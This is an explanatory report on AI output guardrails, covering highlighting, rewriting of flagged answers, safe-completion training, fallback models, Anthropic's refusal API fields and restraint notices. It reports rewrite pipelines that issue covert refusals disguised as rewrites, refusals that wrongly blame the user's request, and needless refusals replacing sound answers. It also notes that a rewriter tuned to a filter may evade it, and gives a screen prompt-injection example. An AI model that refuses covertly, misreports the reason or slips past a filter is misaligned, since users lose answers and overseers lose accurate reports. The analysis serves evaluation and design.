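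Incorrect marks may also cancel out the benefit of correct ones. After their main experiment, Kamei and colleagues gave the same 12 people another 20 answers and reversed the labels on half of them. Quiz accuracy was 90.0% with the correct labels and 78.6% with the reversed ones, about the same as with no marks in the main experiment. The two halves used different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

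A detector that finds an error can also mark text that isn't wrong. The error analysis in *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* describes one answer where the system found the hallucinated span but also marked other spans by mistake.

### What people assume about unmarked text

Readers may assume that the system has checked unmarked text and found it correct. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a detector of doubtful spans, warns about this and advises designers to avoid any visual style that suggests unmarked text is verified.

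The assumption is especially risky when the marks depend on the model's confidence. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can state false things with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. Confidence colours would leave such mistakes unmarked or, in a two-colour scheme, mark them green.

In one of the coding tasks, for example, a programmer who fixed only the highlighted tokens would pass all the automated tests but leave a bug in an unusual case. Three of the nine programmers with the better highlighting made this mistake. The rate was similar without highlighting (two of eleven), so the highlighting may not have caused the mistake, but those who made it with the better highlighting submitted their code sooner.

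Highlighting the facts that support an answer can mislead people. *HoT* (2025) tested such highlights with 63 students, who judged whether a model's answers were right. The highlights helped them confirm correct answers but made them more likely to accept wrong ones.

Labels on a whole answer have a similar problem. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed took "high confidence" to mean that the AI had already double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". In their experiment with 5,151 people, the confidence labels were unrelated to whether the answer was right. Participants rated the accuracy of "high confidence" answers 3.77 out of 5 and "low confidence" ones 3.62. They rated right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, almost the same gap. The meaningless label therefore affected people's judgement about as much as whether the answer was right, although neither affected it much.

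### Warnings that people ignore

The simplest warning is a general one, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", attached to every answer. It needs no detector, but it doesn't help the reader decide which answers to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one randomised trial, for example, that warning didn't change how medical students used ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising.

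The disclaimer that worked in Bo and colleagues' study is an exception, but participants saw it only four times. The researchers doubt that the effect would last and point to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that keep turning out to be unfounded.

Highlighting can cause alarm fatigue too. At the rates in the earlier example, about 69% of flags are false, so a user who checked every mark would usually find nothing wrong. Raising the threshold would make marks rarer and more believable, but it would also leave more bad text unmarked, and readers are less likely to question unmarked text.

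## Rewriting a flagged answer

Rewriting replaces a flagged answer with a new version. It could avoid the problems with blocking, which loses good answers, and highlighting, which leaves harmful ones on the screen. In the earlier bathroom-cleaning example, where redaction deleted the safety warning, a rewriter could produce "Never mix bleach and vinegar, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Use one cleaner at a time and open a window."

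The most detailed test of this idea is the July 2026 study by Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. They ran hard blocks and a rewriting pipeline on the same prompts.

### From the flag to the new answer

Their pipeline has six steps:

1. The output guardrail checks the model's answer. If it raises no flag, the user sees the answer unchanged.
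2. If it raises a flag, a classifier predicts from the user's prompt whether the system should attempt a safe rewrite or refuse.
3. Other classifiers sort the request into one of eight domains.
4. The system picks instructions to match that decision, the domain and the kind of harm the guardrail reported.
5. A language model follows the instructions and writes either a new answer or a refusal that addresses the request and suggests a safe alternative.
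6. The same guardrail re-screens the new text. The user sees it if it passes and gets a hard block if it doesn't. The system makes only one attempt.

Sorting the request can take much longer than rewriting the answer. Hu and colleagues tried using a language model for this, and also *probes*, which are small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. The rewriter was either Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, or the much larger GPT-5. The average times were:

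| Sorted by | Rewritten by | Sorting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B | 13.1 s | 0.7 s | 13.8 s |
| Probes | Qwen3-4B | 0.06 s | 0.41 s | 0.47 s |
| Probes | GPT-5 | 0.06 s | 17.7 s | 17.7 s |

Usefulness stayed between 94.1% and 95.0% across eleven versions of the pipeline, and the slower ones weren't noticeably better, so the main comparison uses probes and Qwen3-4B. The 0.47-second figure excludes the time taken to generate the original answer and run both checks, so the user waits longer than that. Calls to Microsoft's filter averaged between 1.07 and 2.22 seconds, so re-screening probably adds more delay than rewriting.

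Software wrote the final instructions for the rewriter. It tried out different wordings on flagged answers and improved them according to a score. In the version of the pipeline that Hu and colleagues released publicly, the score was

$$0.6 \times \text{passes the filter} + 0.3 \times \text{relevance} + 0.1 \times \text{harmlessness}$$

with extra penalties for text that was empty, reliably harmful or a refusal posing as a rewrite. Most of the score depends on passing one particular filter, so an operator that changes its filter has to repeat this work.

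In one typical rewrite, a user had asked about fetish dating apps, and the model had named and compared several. The filter flagged the answer as sexual content. The rewrite referred only to "interest-based groups" and "community-driven platforms", but it kept the practical advice, such as using a private username and meeting first in a public place. Human reviewers rated it safe and relevant, even though it left out the app names a user might want.

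An operator could also choose between rewriting and refusing based on how serious the violation is. *Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers students' questions about academic policy at the University of South Carolina. The chatbot must not recommend courses, speculate about policy or reveal personal data. After one component drafts an answer, another corrects minor violations and rejects drafts with major ones. If a draft correctly explained how to drop a course but added "You should take statistics instead," removing the recommendation would save the rest of the answer.

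It isn't clear how often Carolina Guide does this. Torkian and Zhou also write that a refusal template replaces the draft after any violation, which contradicts the distinction between minor and major ones. In a test, the chatbot refused 12 of 14 unsafe questions and answered 14 of 15 harmless ones, but the results don't separate corrected answers from others. The chatbot also rewrites some questions. If it rejects a question as out of scope but finds related policies, it offers rephrased versions that the student can click.

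### Where to put the filter

Hu and colleagues compared input and response filters, as described earlier, before adding rewriting. People labelled the results for the 1,250 hand-written prompts, which covered sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. For the 5,654 ToxicChat prompts, GPT-5 wrote the answers, a small public model did the filtering, and other language models graded the results. The second set is therefore weaker evidence about harm, but it shows whether the pattern holds with a different filter.

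Each cell gives the result for the hand-written prompts first and ToxicChat second.

| Configuration | Usefulness | Harmful Exposure | Blocked turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 94.00% / 95.79% | 3.68% / 1.33% | 0% / 0% |
| Block on input | 47.84% / 84.31% | 1.28% / 0.28% | 49.76% / 12.84% |
| Block on response | 85.68% / 92.55% | 2.40% / 0.62% | 9.60% / 4.07% |
| Block on either | 45.84% / 83.20% | 0.96% / 0.19% | 52.08% / 14.04% |
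| Rewrite flagged response | 95.04% / 95.99% | 2.40% / 0.62% | 0.24% / 0.50% |

The response filter did best on Usefulness partly because the models gave harmless answers to 581 of the 618 hand-written prompts that annotators judged harmful.

With the input filter, the system showed 14 fewer harmful answers than with the response filter, but also 473 fewer useful ones, or about 34 useful answers lost for each additional harmful one avoided. The response filter lost 104 useful answers to stop 16 harmful ones, or 6.5 for each harmful answer stopped.

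Hu and colleagues suggest that an operator set a ceiling on Harmful Exposure, then choose the configuration with the highest Usefulness that stays under it. For the three hard blocks, this gives:

| Ceiling, hand-written prompts | Ceiling, ToxicChat | Best place to block |
|---|---|---|
| 2.40% or more | 0.62% or more | Response |
| 1.28% to just under 2.40% | 0.28% to just under 0.62% | Input |
| 0.96% to just under 1.28% | 0.19% to just under 0.28% | Either |
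| Below 0.96% | Below 0.19% | None is good enough |

These cut-offs are less exact than they look. The 2.40% comes from 30 harmful answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.69% to 3.41%. Lowering the ceiling from 2.4% to 2.3% would nearly halve Usefulness on the hand-written prompts, even though a difference that small could easily be chance.

Rewriting meets the same ceilings as blocking the response and has higher Usefulness, so it replaces blocking the response in the first row. It would help little for an operator that needs a lower ceiling and therefore blocks when either the input or the response is flagged. There, 622 of the 651 blocked turns end at the input filter, before there is an answer to rewrite, so rewriting could recover at most the other 29.

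### What rewriting recovered

On the hand-written prompts, rewriting flagged answers instead of blocking them raised Usefulness by 9.36 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 7.76 to 11.04). The table below shows what happened to the flagged answers.

| | Hand-written prompts | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 120 | 230 |
| Flagged answers that were harmful | 16 | 40 |
| Sent for rewriting | 37 | 146 |
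| Sent for refusal | 83 | 84 |
| New text shown after re-screening | 117 | 202 |
| Blocked after re-screening | 3 | 28 |

Of the 120 flags on the hand-written prompts, 104 were false positives. Reviewers had rated all 104 answers relevant, so users would have received them if the system had no check. Most of the useful answers that rewriting recovered therefore made up for ones the filter had wrongly flagged. Compared with no check, rewriting added only 13 useful turns out of 1,250 on the hand-written prompts and 11 out of 5,654 on ToxicChat. But it also kept 16 harmful answers from users on the hand-written prompts and 40 on ToxicChat.

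The gain would be much smaller in an ordinary product because the filter flags fewer answers. When Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 real inputs from two days of production traffic, a response filter blocked 0.11% of the turns. They didn't test rewriting on this traffic, but even if it had turned every block into a useful answer, Usefulness would have risen by only 0.11 percentage points. That could still matter to a large service, because it would mean about 1,100 more useful answers per million turns.

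### Rewrites that are really refusals

A turn can count as "recovered" even if the user only gets a refusal. The pipeline sent only 37 of the 120 flagged answers for rewriting, so at least 80 of the 117 texts it showed were refusals. These still counted towards Usefulness, which includes relevant refusals. If only rewritten answers counted as recovered, the gain over blocking would be at most 3.0 percentage points instead of 9.36.

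Many of the refusals also replaced a better answer. Only 16 flagged answers were harmful, so at least 67 of the 83 answers sent for refusal were harmless. In one case, a user wrote that Hindus were less successful because they weren't intelligent. The model called this a harmful stereotype and explained how education, economic opportunity and discrimination affect success. The filter flagged this answer, and the pipeline replaced it with a short refusal that began "This request violates our policy" and suggested looking at evidence instead. Reviewers gave both versions the top relevance score, so Usefulness doesn't reflect the loss.

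The notice in that refusal is misleading too. The user reads that the request was the problem, although the guardrail had flagged the model's answer, and doesn't learn that the system had written a rebuttal and withheld it. Hu and colleagues examined 72 of the refusals by hand and found that 39% used the phrase "violates our policy".

The pipeline probably refuses so often because it bases that decision on the prompt. Like an input filter, it may mistakenly refuse a prompt that sounds hateful even when the model has answered it well. Of the 120 flagged answers, 94 responded to prompts that annotators had labelled harmful, but in the production replay, about 81% of the blocked turns began with a prompt automatically labelled harmless. A pipeline running on real traffic might therefore attempt more rewrites and refuse less often.

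Sending an answer for rewriting doesn't guarantee a real rewrite, however. On ToxicChat, a language model that graded the 146 attempted rewrites classified 31 as covert refusals. Counting the 84 intended refusals, the pipeline wrote a refusal for half of the 230 flagged answers.

Hu and colleagues also tried removing the refusal option and telling the model to rewrite everything. This produced 200 useful responses to the 230 flagged answers, compared with 194 for the selected design. But 106 of the 230 outputs were covert refusals, and the grader rated the real rewrites as less helpful, with an average of 3.46 out of 5 compared with 3.75. People haven't checked these grades. Still, an operator that looked only at Usefulness would have chosen this version, which covertly refused almost half the time.

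### Passing the same check

Users saw the same 30 harmful answers on the hand-written prompts, and the same 35 on ToxicChat, whether the system blocked or rewrote flagged answers. The filter never flagged these harmful answers, so neither action could affect them, and the equal counts are not strong evidence that rewriting is as safe as blocking. Rewriting can at best match blocking on Harmful Exposure, and it does worse if it produces harmful text that passes the check.

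The equal counts therefore mean that reviewers found nothing harmful in the 117 new texts. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If 2.5% of such texts were harmful, a sample this size would still contain none about 5% of the time. Most of the texts were also refusals, which are easier to make harmless than full answers.

Re-screening provides limited protection. The filter missed 30 of the 46 harmful original answers, so it could miss harmful rewrites as well. In five of the eleven versions of the pipeline, an automatic grader found one or two harmful texts that had passed re-screening.

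This problem is made worse because the rewriter's instructions were optimised mainly to get text past a filter. The rewriter might therefore avoid words that trigger the filter while keeping a harmful meaning. Passing a second check that was not used in the optimisation would be better evidence that a rewrite is harmless.

*PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies even more heavily on a single check. The system identifies the policies an answer seems to violate and gives their text to the rewriter. It then re-checks the result and tries again if necessary, up to a fixed limit, after which the user gets a refusal. The same check also chooses the rewriter's training examples, by selecting the candidate rewrites it scores as safest. Bei and colleagues used separate language models to grade the finished rewrites, and their rewriter generally had the best overall scores. But when the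 system is running, only the original check decides whether to show a rewrite.

Retrying has another cost. Suppose a check misses a harmful rewrite with probability *m*. In the worst case, where every new version is harmful and the misses are independent, the chance that the user sees one within *k* attempts is

$$1 - (1-m)^k$$

With *m* at 10%, the chance that harmful text gets through rises from 10% after one attempt to about 41% after five. Real rewriters should do better, especially if they are given the reason the previous version failed. *RAIL Guard* (2026), for example, describes a system that shows the rewriter which of eight criteria an answer failed and why. But every extra attempt still gives harmful text another chance to get through, which blocking after the first failure would avoid.

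Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*, set no limit on revisions. One model answered a prompt, a second judged the answer against 15 guidelines on fairness, and a third revised it until the judge accepted it. The team used 262 prompts chosen to provoke biased answers and tried every way of assigning GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to the three roles.

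Every answer eventually passed, but this is little evidence of quality because the system kept rewriting each answer until the judge passed it. The averages for the eight combinations were between 1.4 and 4.0 rounds, although one answer took 144.

The judges found 221 violations when Claude answered, judged and revised, but 1,763 when Claude answered and GPT-4o mini judged and revised. The choice of models evidently affects both what counts as a violation and how hard it is to fix. Parziale and colleagues ran the loop without a limit to see how much revision was needed, but they recommend setting a limit in real products.

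### What rewrites leave out

A rewrite can pass the check and address the topic but still lose something important. In Hu and colleagues' manual review, the 37 real rewrites averaged 248 words, down from 382 in the original answers. The refusals averaged 61 words, down from 326.

The most worrying losses were in conversations about self-harm. Some original answers included a crisis hotline or other sources of help that the rewritten versions left out. Someone at risk could receive a response that is rated harmless, relevant and useful but lacks the phone number they most need. The available records don't show how often this happened.

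Neither Usefulness nor Harmful Exposure would detect this, because both are scored on the final text without comparing it with the original. Hu and colleagues recommend extra safeguards for sensitive domains. One simple safeguard would be to copy crisis information from the original into the new version, so that the rewriter wouldn't have to assess its importance.

Vaguer wording can also cause smaller losses. Software compared the meaning of each real ToxicChat rewrite with that of the original, and the average similarity was 0.52, where 1 means that the numerical representations of the two texts point in the same direction. This score isn't a percentage of the content, and some of the difference is intentional because a good rewrite removes harmful material. It is still a reason to compare the two texts and check what disappeared.

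### Training the model to give the harmless part

An alternative is to train the original model to leave out harmful details, so that there is less to rewrite. OpenAI calls this *safe completion* and introduced it with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a request for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a firework from a distance. The request is *dual-use* because the information could help with either a fireworks display or an explosive device.

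OpenAI's earlier o3 model had learned to either comply or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. It gave full specifications for one wording of the request and refused another that asked for the same information. GPT-5 declined to give the figures but pointed the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist and a circuit template without numbers. GPT-5's answer is an example of *partial compliance*, which means giving general information but leaving out the details someone would need to act on it.

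The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose among a direct answer, a safe completion, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second, the model answers safety-related prompts and receives a reward

$$r = h \times s$$

where *h* measures helpfulness and *s* measures safety, each from 0 to 1. A hypothetical set of scores for the fireworks request shows why the two are multiplied:

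| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General guidance and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

If the training added the scores instead of multiplying them, the full specifications would earn 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would favor the refusal only slightly. Multiplication gives no reward for a dangerous answer, however helpful it is, and still rewards the model for offering safe help.

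OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. The test used to be whether the user was seeking instructions, and is now whether the answer would make harmful action materially easier. For example, the model can give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, but not a procedure. If the user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even the overview.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and generated four answers to each. The safe-completion version was safer than the one trained to refuse when prompts were dual-use, and the two were about equally safe when prompts were harmless or malicious.

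Human reviewers also compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe completions and 87% of the other answers as safe. They found the safe completion more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other answer more helpful in 30%. The reviewers hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, so these ratings don't just reflect how well each model followed it.

The mistakes of safe-completion models tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, so safe-completion training may not explain the whole difference.

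Like the measure of Usefulness, the automatic helpfulness scores are higher for better refusals. A bare refusal scores 1 out of 4, and a response that gives only safety education scores 2. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion version gained more than a point, which it could do without giving any of the information requested.

The term "safe completion" has since broadened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", which measures only whether the model avoids disallowed responses and actions. A model that refused everything would score perfectly, so OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals separately.

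Models already give partial answers fairly often, but they refuse more often. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested leading models on prompts about biological research. They complied fully 52.8% of the time, complied partially 15.8% and refused directly 29.1%.

Other training methods resemble parts of the rewriting pipeline more closely. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to plan a short answer, check whether it is safe and then write the final response. The same model drafts and checks the answer, so a mistaken belief about what is harmful could affect both steps. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's decision to refuse but adjusts its internal activations so that the refusal includes an explanation and alternatives.

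A system that uses safe completion still has to decide what to do with flagged answers. GPT-5 wrote all the ToxicChat answers in the study by Hu and colleagues, and the filter still flagged 230 of them, of which only 40 were harmful. A model that discusses a sensitive topic without giving dangerous details may still use words that trigger a filter.

A company that rents a model from another developer usually can't retrain it for safe completion, but it can add a rewriter. The system then has both the original and the rewritten text, so it can record the change and attach a notice automatically. With safe completion, there may be no fuller answer to compare, so the user learns that something is missing only if the model mentions it, as GPT-5 did when it declined to give the figures for the firework.

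## Telling the user that output was restrained

A restraint notice can be as short as "Answer withheld". That is honest, but it leaves the user guessing about the reason and what to do next. A fuller notice has up to five parts:

| Part | Why the user needs it |
|---|---|
| That the system restrained something | To rule out a software fault, and to know that the answer may be incomplete |
| What the system did | To tell a missing answer from a shortened or rewritten one |
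| Which policy area applied | To recognise a mistake, or see why the topic is sensitive |
| Who decided | To know whether a person or an automatic check was responsible, and which company to contact |
| What the user can do next | To get help some other way |

Real notices often leave some of these out. IBM's "[Potentially harmful text removed]" has only the first two. GOV.UK Chat's message about its content guidelines suggested a next step, rephrasing the question, but rephrasing it didn't help the Which? writer who tried.

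For a hard block on an answer about medication, a notice could read:

> An automatic check withheld this answer because it may contain unsafe medical advice. The check can be wrong. You can rephrase the question, report a mistake or ask a pharmacist.

If the system redacts a customer's phone number from the heating engineer's summary, the notice can go in the gap:

> [Phone number removed by our privacy filter. The office can give it to you.]

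For the rewritten answer about dating apps:

> An automatic check flagged the first version of this answer for sexual content, so another model rewrote it and left out the names of specific apps.

And for a fallback:

> Claude Opus 4.8 wrote this answer instead of Claude Fable 5 because an automatic check linked this conversation to cybersecurity risks. You can edit your message and try Fable 5 again.

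The rewrite notice is the hardest to produce automatically, because writing its last sentence requires comparing the original and rewritten output. "Some details may be missing" would be easier to produce, but it wouldn't help the user decide whether to look elsewhere.

### Passing the request to another model

Anthropic uses fallback for Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes small classifiers that detect when someone asks the model to do certain biology tasks, or when it produces a harmful output. The system then sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so can't help a malicious user as much. In its consumer apps, Anthropic sends requests about offensive cybersecurity techniques to Opus 4.8.

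The safety of a fallback depends on the second model's limited abilities and its own safeguards, rather than on what a rewriter leaves out. Fallback therefore suits harmful tasks that require expertise, such as modifying a virus. It would do little about an insult or a stranger's home address, which a weaker model can write just as well.

In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, a hard block on all 288 flagged answers lost 198 good ones. Suppose a fallback model answers 190 of those 198 requests well, but also gives harmful answers to 9 of the 90 requests whose original answers were harmful. Usefulness then rises from 97.02% under the hard block to at least 98.92%, and Harmful Exposure rises from 0.10% to 0.19%. The rise in Harmful Exposure may overstate the added harm, because the metric counts a weak model's vague recipe the same as a strong model's precise one.

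### Anthropic's refusal interface

Other companies' software sends requests to Claude through Anthropic's API. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents what that software receives when a safety classifier declines a request. The response has the status code 200, which web services use for success, and its "stop_reason" field is "refusal". If the classifier acts before the model has written anything, the answer is empty.

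A further field, "stop_details", contains a category and usually a one-sentence explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Anthropic may change the wording of these explanations, so it advises developers to display them but not to write code that depends on them. The categories are:

| Category | What the classifier suspects | Does Anthropic charge for a refusal before any output? |
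|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help with malware or other cyber harm | No |
| bio | Help with biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | An attempt to get the model's internal reasoning into the answer | Yes |
| general_harms | Another breach of the usage policy | No |

Anthropic warns that harmless work can also trigger four of the five categories, all except reasoning extraction. Some refusals fit no named category, and their category and explanation are both empty. An accurate notice of such a refusal would have to leave out the policy area.

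A "refusal" here is a classifier's decision about the request or the output, not Claude itself declining in words.

The "frontier_llm" category enforces Anthropic's commercial terms, so an application that described every refusal as a safety measure would mislead users whose requests were refused under it.

A developer can turn on fallback by adding one setting to the request. Anthropic then chooses the second model according to the category, or the developer can name up to three models for the API to try in order. Some categories have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands. The response records a fallback in three places:

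| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| "model" | The model that produced the returned message |
| A "fallback" marker within the answer | The model that declined, the model that took over, and the refusal category |
| "usage.iterations" | Every attempt, with the model and the number of tokens it read and wrote |

In one of Anthropic's examples, Fable 5 processes 535 tokens and generates none before the refusal. Opus 4.8 then generates a 264-token answer. The answer begins with the marker, which gives the category as "cyber". The record lists the attempts in order.

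These fields are enough to write most of a notice, but they are less useful for telling the user what to do next. One field can name another model to try, but only when the API skipped a fallback attempt, for example because the second model had reached its rate limit. The user then gets a refusal that the fallback would normally have prevented. A notice that mentioned only cyber harm would leave out that waiting a minute might solve the problem.

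### When the switch comes partway through an answer

A classifier can also stop an answer that is already streaming. If the developer hasn't set up a fallback, Anthropic advises discarding the partial text. If there is a fallback, the text stays, the API inserts the marker at the point of the switch, and the second model continues from there.

The user then has one answer written by two models. Only the first model's name appears at the start of the stream, so an application that doesn't check the name again will mislabel the answer. The text the user has already read also stays on the screen, so fallback has the same weakness as other checks that run during streaming.

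If the answer isn't streaming, the API drops the partial text and the second model starts over without seeing it. The same request can therefore produce an answer written by both models in an application that streams, and one written only by the second model in an application that doesn't.

### Later answers from the fallback model

Once a conversation has fallen back, the API records which model answered. For about an hour, it sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model if they have fallback turned on. Anthropic calls this *sticky routing*. Without it, the first model's classifier would probably decline every new turn because the flagged message is still in the conversation, and the developer would pay for some of those failed attempts. To identify the conversation, the API stores a hash (a short code computed from the text) instead of the messages.

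Sticky routing makes a false positive worse for the user. If a classifier wrongly flags the second message in a ten-message conversation, the weaker model may also answer the eight messages after it, although no check flagged any of them.

These later answers are also easy to leave unlabelled. They carry no fallback marker, because no model declined that turn, so the developer has to check the "model" field and the record of attempts instead. An application that shows a notice only when it finds a marker would show one for the first switch but none for the rest of the conversation.

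*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets a stricter rule for harnesses, the software that sends requests to a model, runs its tools and shows the results to a person. A harness should label every reply that comes from a model other than the one the person picked. Some harnesses instead announce the switch once, which someone who scrolls straight to the latest answer can easily miss.

### Which refusals cost money

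Anthropic charges for some refusals even though the user receives nothing. It says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. As of September 2026, it charges only in the three categories where it has measured few false positives. This is a sensible way to limit unfair charges, but a biologist whose harmless request triggers the classifier is still charged.

If the refusal comes partway through an answer, Anthropic charges for the request and for the text already produced, whatever the category. A fallback adds the cost of the second model's attempt.

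Switching models can carry a further cost. A model caches the earlier part of a conversation to avoid processing it again at full price, but the second model can't use the first model's cache, so it has to process the whole conversation from scratch. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund for this. The refusal includes a code, and a developer who sends it back with the retry within five minutes pays as though the whole conversation had been with the second model. Automatic fallback applies the refund without the developer's help.

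### From the developer to the user

In its own apps, Anthropic controls both the fallback to a less capable model and the notice to the user. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the user sees a message about the switch and the answer is labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. The less capable model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the original request is still in the conversation, the classifier may flag it again, so Anthropic suggests editing the message before switching back.

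With the API, Anthropic informs the developer, who decides what to tell the user. Fallback is on by default in the apps, but in the API developers set it up themselves. They can then pass on every detail, or show the second model's answer with no label, which hides the restriction from the user. This can happen by accident, because software that ignores unfamiliar fields will still display the answer.

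Refusals can go unnoticed in a similar way, because many companies monitor their software by counting error codes, and a refusal doesn't have one. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alert if the gap between them grows. In an agent (a system in which the model carries out tasks with tools), a tool may itself call a model. The main request's fallback setting doesn't apply to that call, so part of the work can end in a refusal that the user never hears about.

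By default, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) tool for testing AI models, usually gives a refusal a score of zero. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes this score as "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". A researcher testing a model's hacking skills could therefore mistake a block by a strict classifier for a lack of ability. Inspect has an option to raise an error on any refusal instead. It also labels and counts answers from a fallback model, so that the researcher doesn't credit one model with another's work.

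A next step that helps the developer can be useless to the user. For example, refusals for reasoning extraction usually come from a prompt that asks the model to write out its reasoning, and that request may be in the developer's hidden instructions. If so, telling the user to rephrase the question wouldn't help, because the developer has to fix the instructions.

### Giving the true reason

Joshi's study turns 30 decisions about building a harness into rules that a developer can test. The rule for refusals has three parts:

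1. The harness never shows a blocked or refused reply as an answer, and doesn't run any actions from it that haven't already started.
2. The message to the user gives the true reason and identifies whose decision it was.
3. The harness tells the model which actions did run.

The first part matters because a blocked reply may look finished. It might stop after three good paragraphs, just before a warning, or it might include a command to delete files. A separate rule allows a harness to keep a partial reply if it marks the text as partial and continues it. Anthropic's fallback during streaming works this way if the application displays the marker.

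Joshi tested these rules mainly on Crewroom, a harness Joshi built. Crewroom failed the second part. When one type of connection returned a refusal, Crewroom reported an empty response and resent the request, so the user would have blamed a glitch. The retry was probably pointless too, since Anthropic warns that the same model will usually refuse the request again. Each attempt would also cost money in a category where Anthropic charges for refusals.

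The study is better evidence that these mistakes happen than that they are common. Joshi scored the harness alone and found that 11 of the 30 checklist items held, 14 didn't, and 5 were untested. Some of the rules also came from looking at other harnesses, so those harnesses can't be used to confirm the rules independently. But the failures are easy to imagine elsewhere. For example, Joshi lists a refusal message that links to the wrong company's policy, which would send a user with a complaint to someone who can't help.

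A notice can also be wrong about what triggered the check. In Claude's apps, the classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so, as Anthropic acknowledges, something the user didn't type can trigger a block. "Your request broke our rules" would then be unfair, and editing the message might not help. This is why the sample fallback notice refers to "this conversation". Some refusals in the rewriting study by Hu and colleagues also blamed the request unfairly.

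### When the notice reveals the secret

A specific notice is usually more useful, but sometimes it reveals details the system needs to protect. Suppose a manager asks a company assistant why Sam will be away next week, and it replies, "I removed a sentence about Sam's medical treatment." The manager can now infer the reason for Sam's absence, even though the sentence was removed.

*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) treats this kind of notice as a leak. It proposes software that sits between a shared screen and an AI assistant. In one example, the screen shows a support ticket, a secret key for a computer system, and text telling the assistant to reveal the key. The software replaces the key with "[REDACTED]" before the assistant reads the screen, then checks the assistant's reply before the user sees it. This output guardrail looks for the key itself and for any reply that acknowledges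 that protected content exists, what category it belongs to, or what format it has.

An ordinary restraint notice can reveal that protected content exists ("something is missing"), its category ("health information") and its format ("a 16-digit number"). Among PerceptFence's placeholders, "[REDACTED]" reveals less than "[EMAIL]" or "[PERSON]", but the more specific ones help the assistant understand the surrounding text.

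The evidence that the guardrail works is thin. Negi and Beshane tested it on only 11 invented scenarios. The guardrail matches phrases chosen in advance, so it could miss a hint worded differently. They define a measure for indirect hints but don't report it separately. Used without the other protections, the guardrail prevented every leak in the 10 scenarios with sensitive content, but only by blocking the whole reply each time.

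A simple precaution is to base the notice on the question instead of on what the system found. If the company assistant always replies "I can't discuss the reasons for anyone's absence," the manager learns nothing about Sam, because the reply would be the same if Sam were on holiday. The manager still learns that a restriction exists and what it covers.

The system can keep a fuller record for the people who maintain it. PerceptFence logs each decision without copying the protected text, so an engineer could investigate a mistake without seeing the key. The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5, by contrast, was about hiding the restriction altogether.

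### Does the law require a notice?

The closest legal duty is in the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services such as social networks and search engines. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 17 requires hosting services to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" for certain restrictions. It covers much the same ground as a full restraint notice:

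| Part of a notice | What Article 17 requires |
|---|---|
| What the service did | The type of restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the countries it covers |
| Which policy area applied | The law or contract term, and why the content breaches it |
| Who decided | Whether the service used automated means, and whether it acted on a report or its own investigation |
| What the user can do next | How to complain, use an out-of-court process or go to court |

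The duty in Article 17 of the DSA probably doesn't apply when a chatbot withholds an answer, because the answer comes from the model rather than the user. Article 17 covers restrictions on "information provided by the recipient of the service", such as a social media post. The DSA defines hosting in similar terms, as storing information that a user has provided and asked the service to store.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, agree that a model's outputs don't meet the definition of hosting, although they want the DSA to cover ChatGPT broadly. They argue that ChatGPT does host users' prompts, which it stores so that conversations can continue, and custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users create and can share. If they are right, OpenAI would have to give a statement of reasons to someone whose custom GPT it removed for breaking its terms.

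A refusal based on the prompt is a harder case. Article 17 also covers suspending a service "in whole or in part" because of information the user provided. If prompts count as hosted information, a user could argue that refusing to answer one is a partial suspension. That argument would be weak, since each refusal affects only one answer and the user can still send other prompts. But it is stronger for an input check than for an output guardrail, which acts on the model's text.

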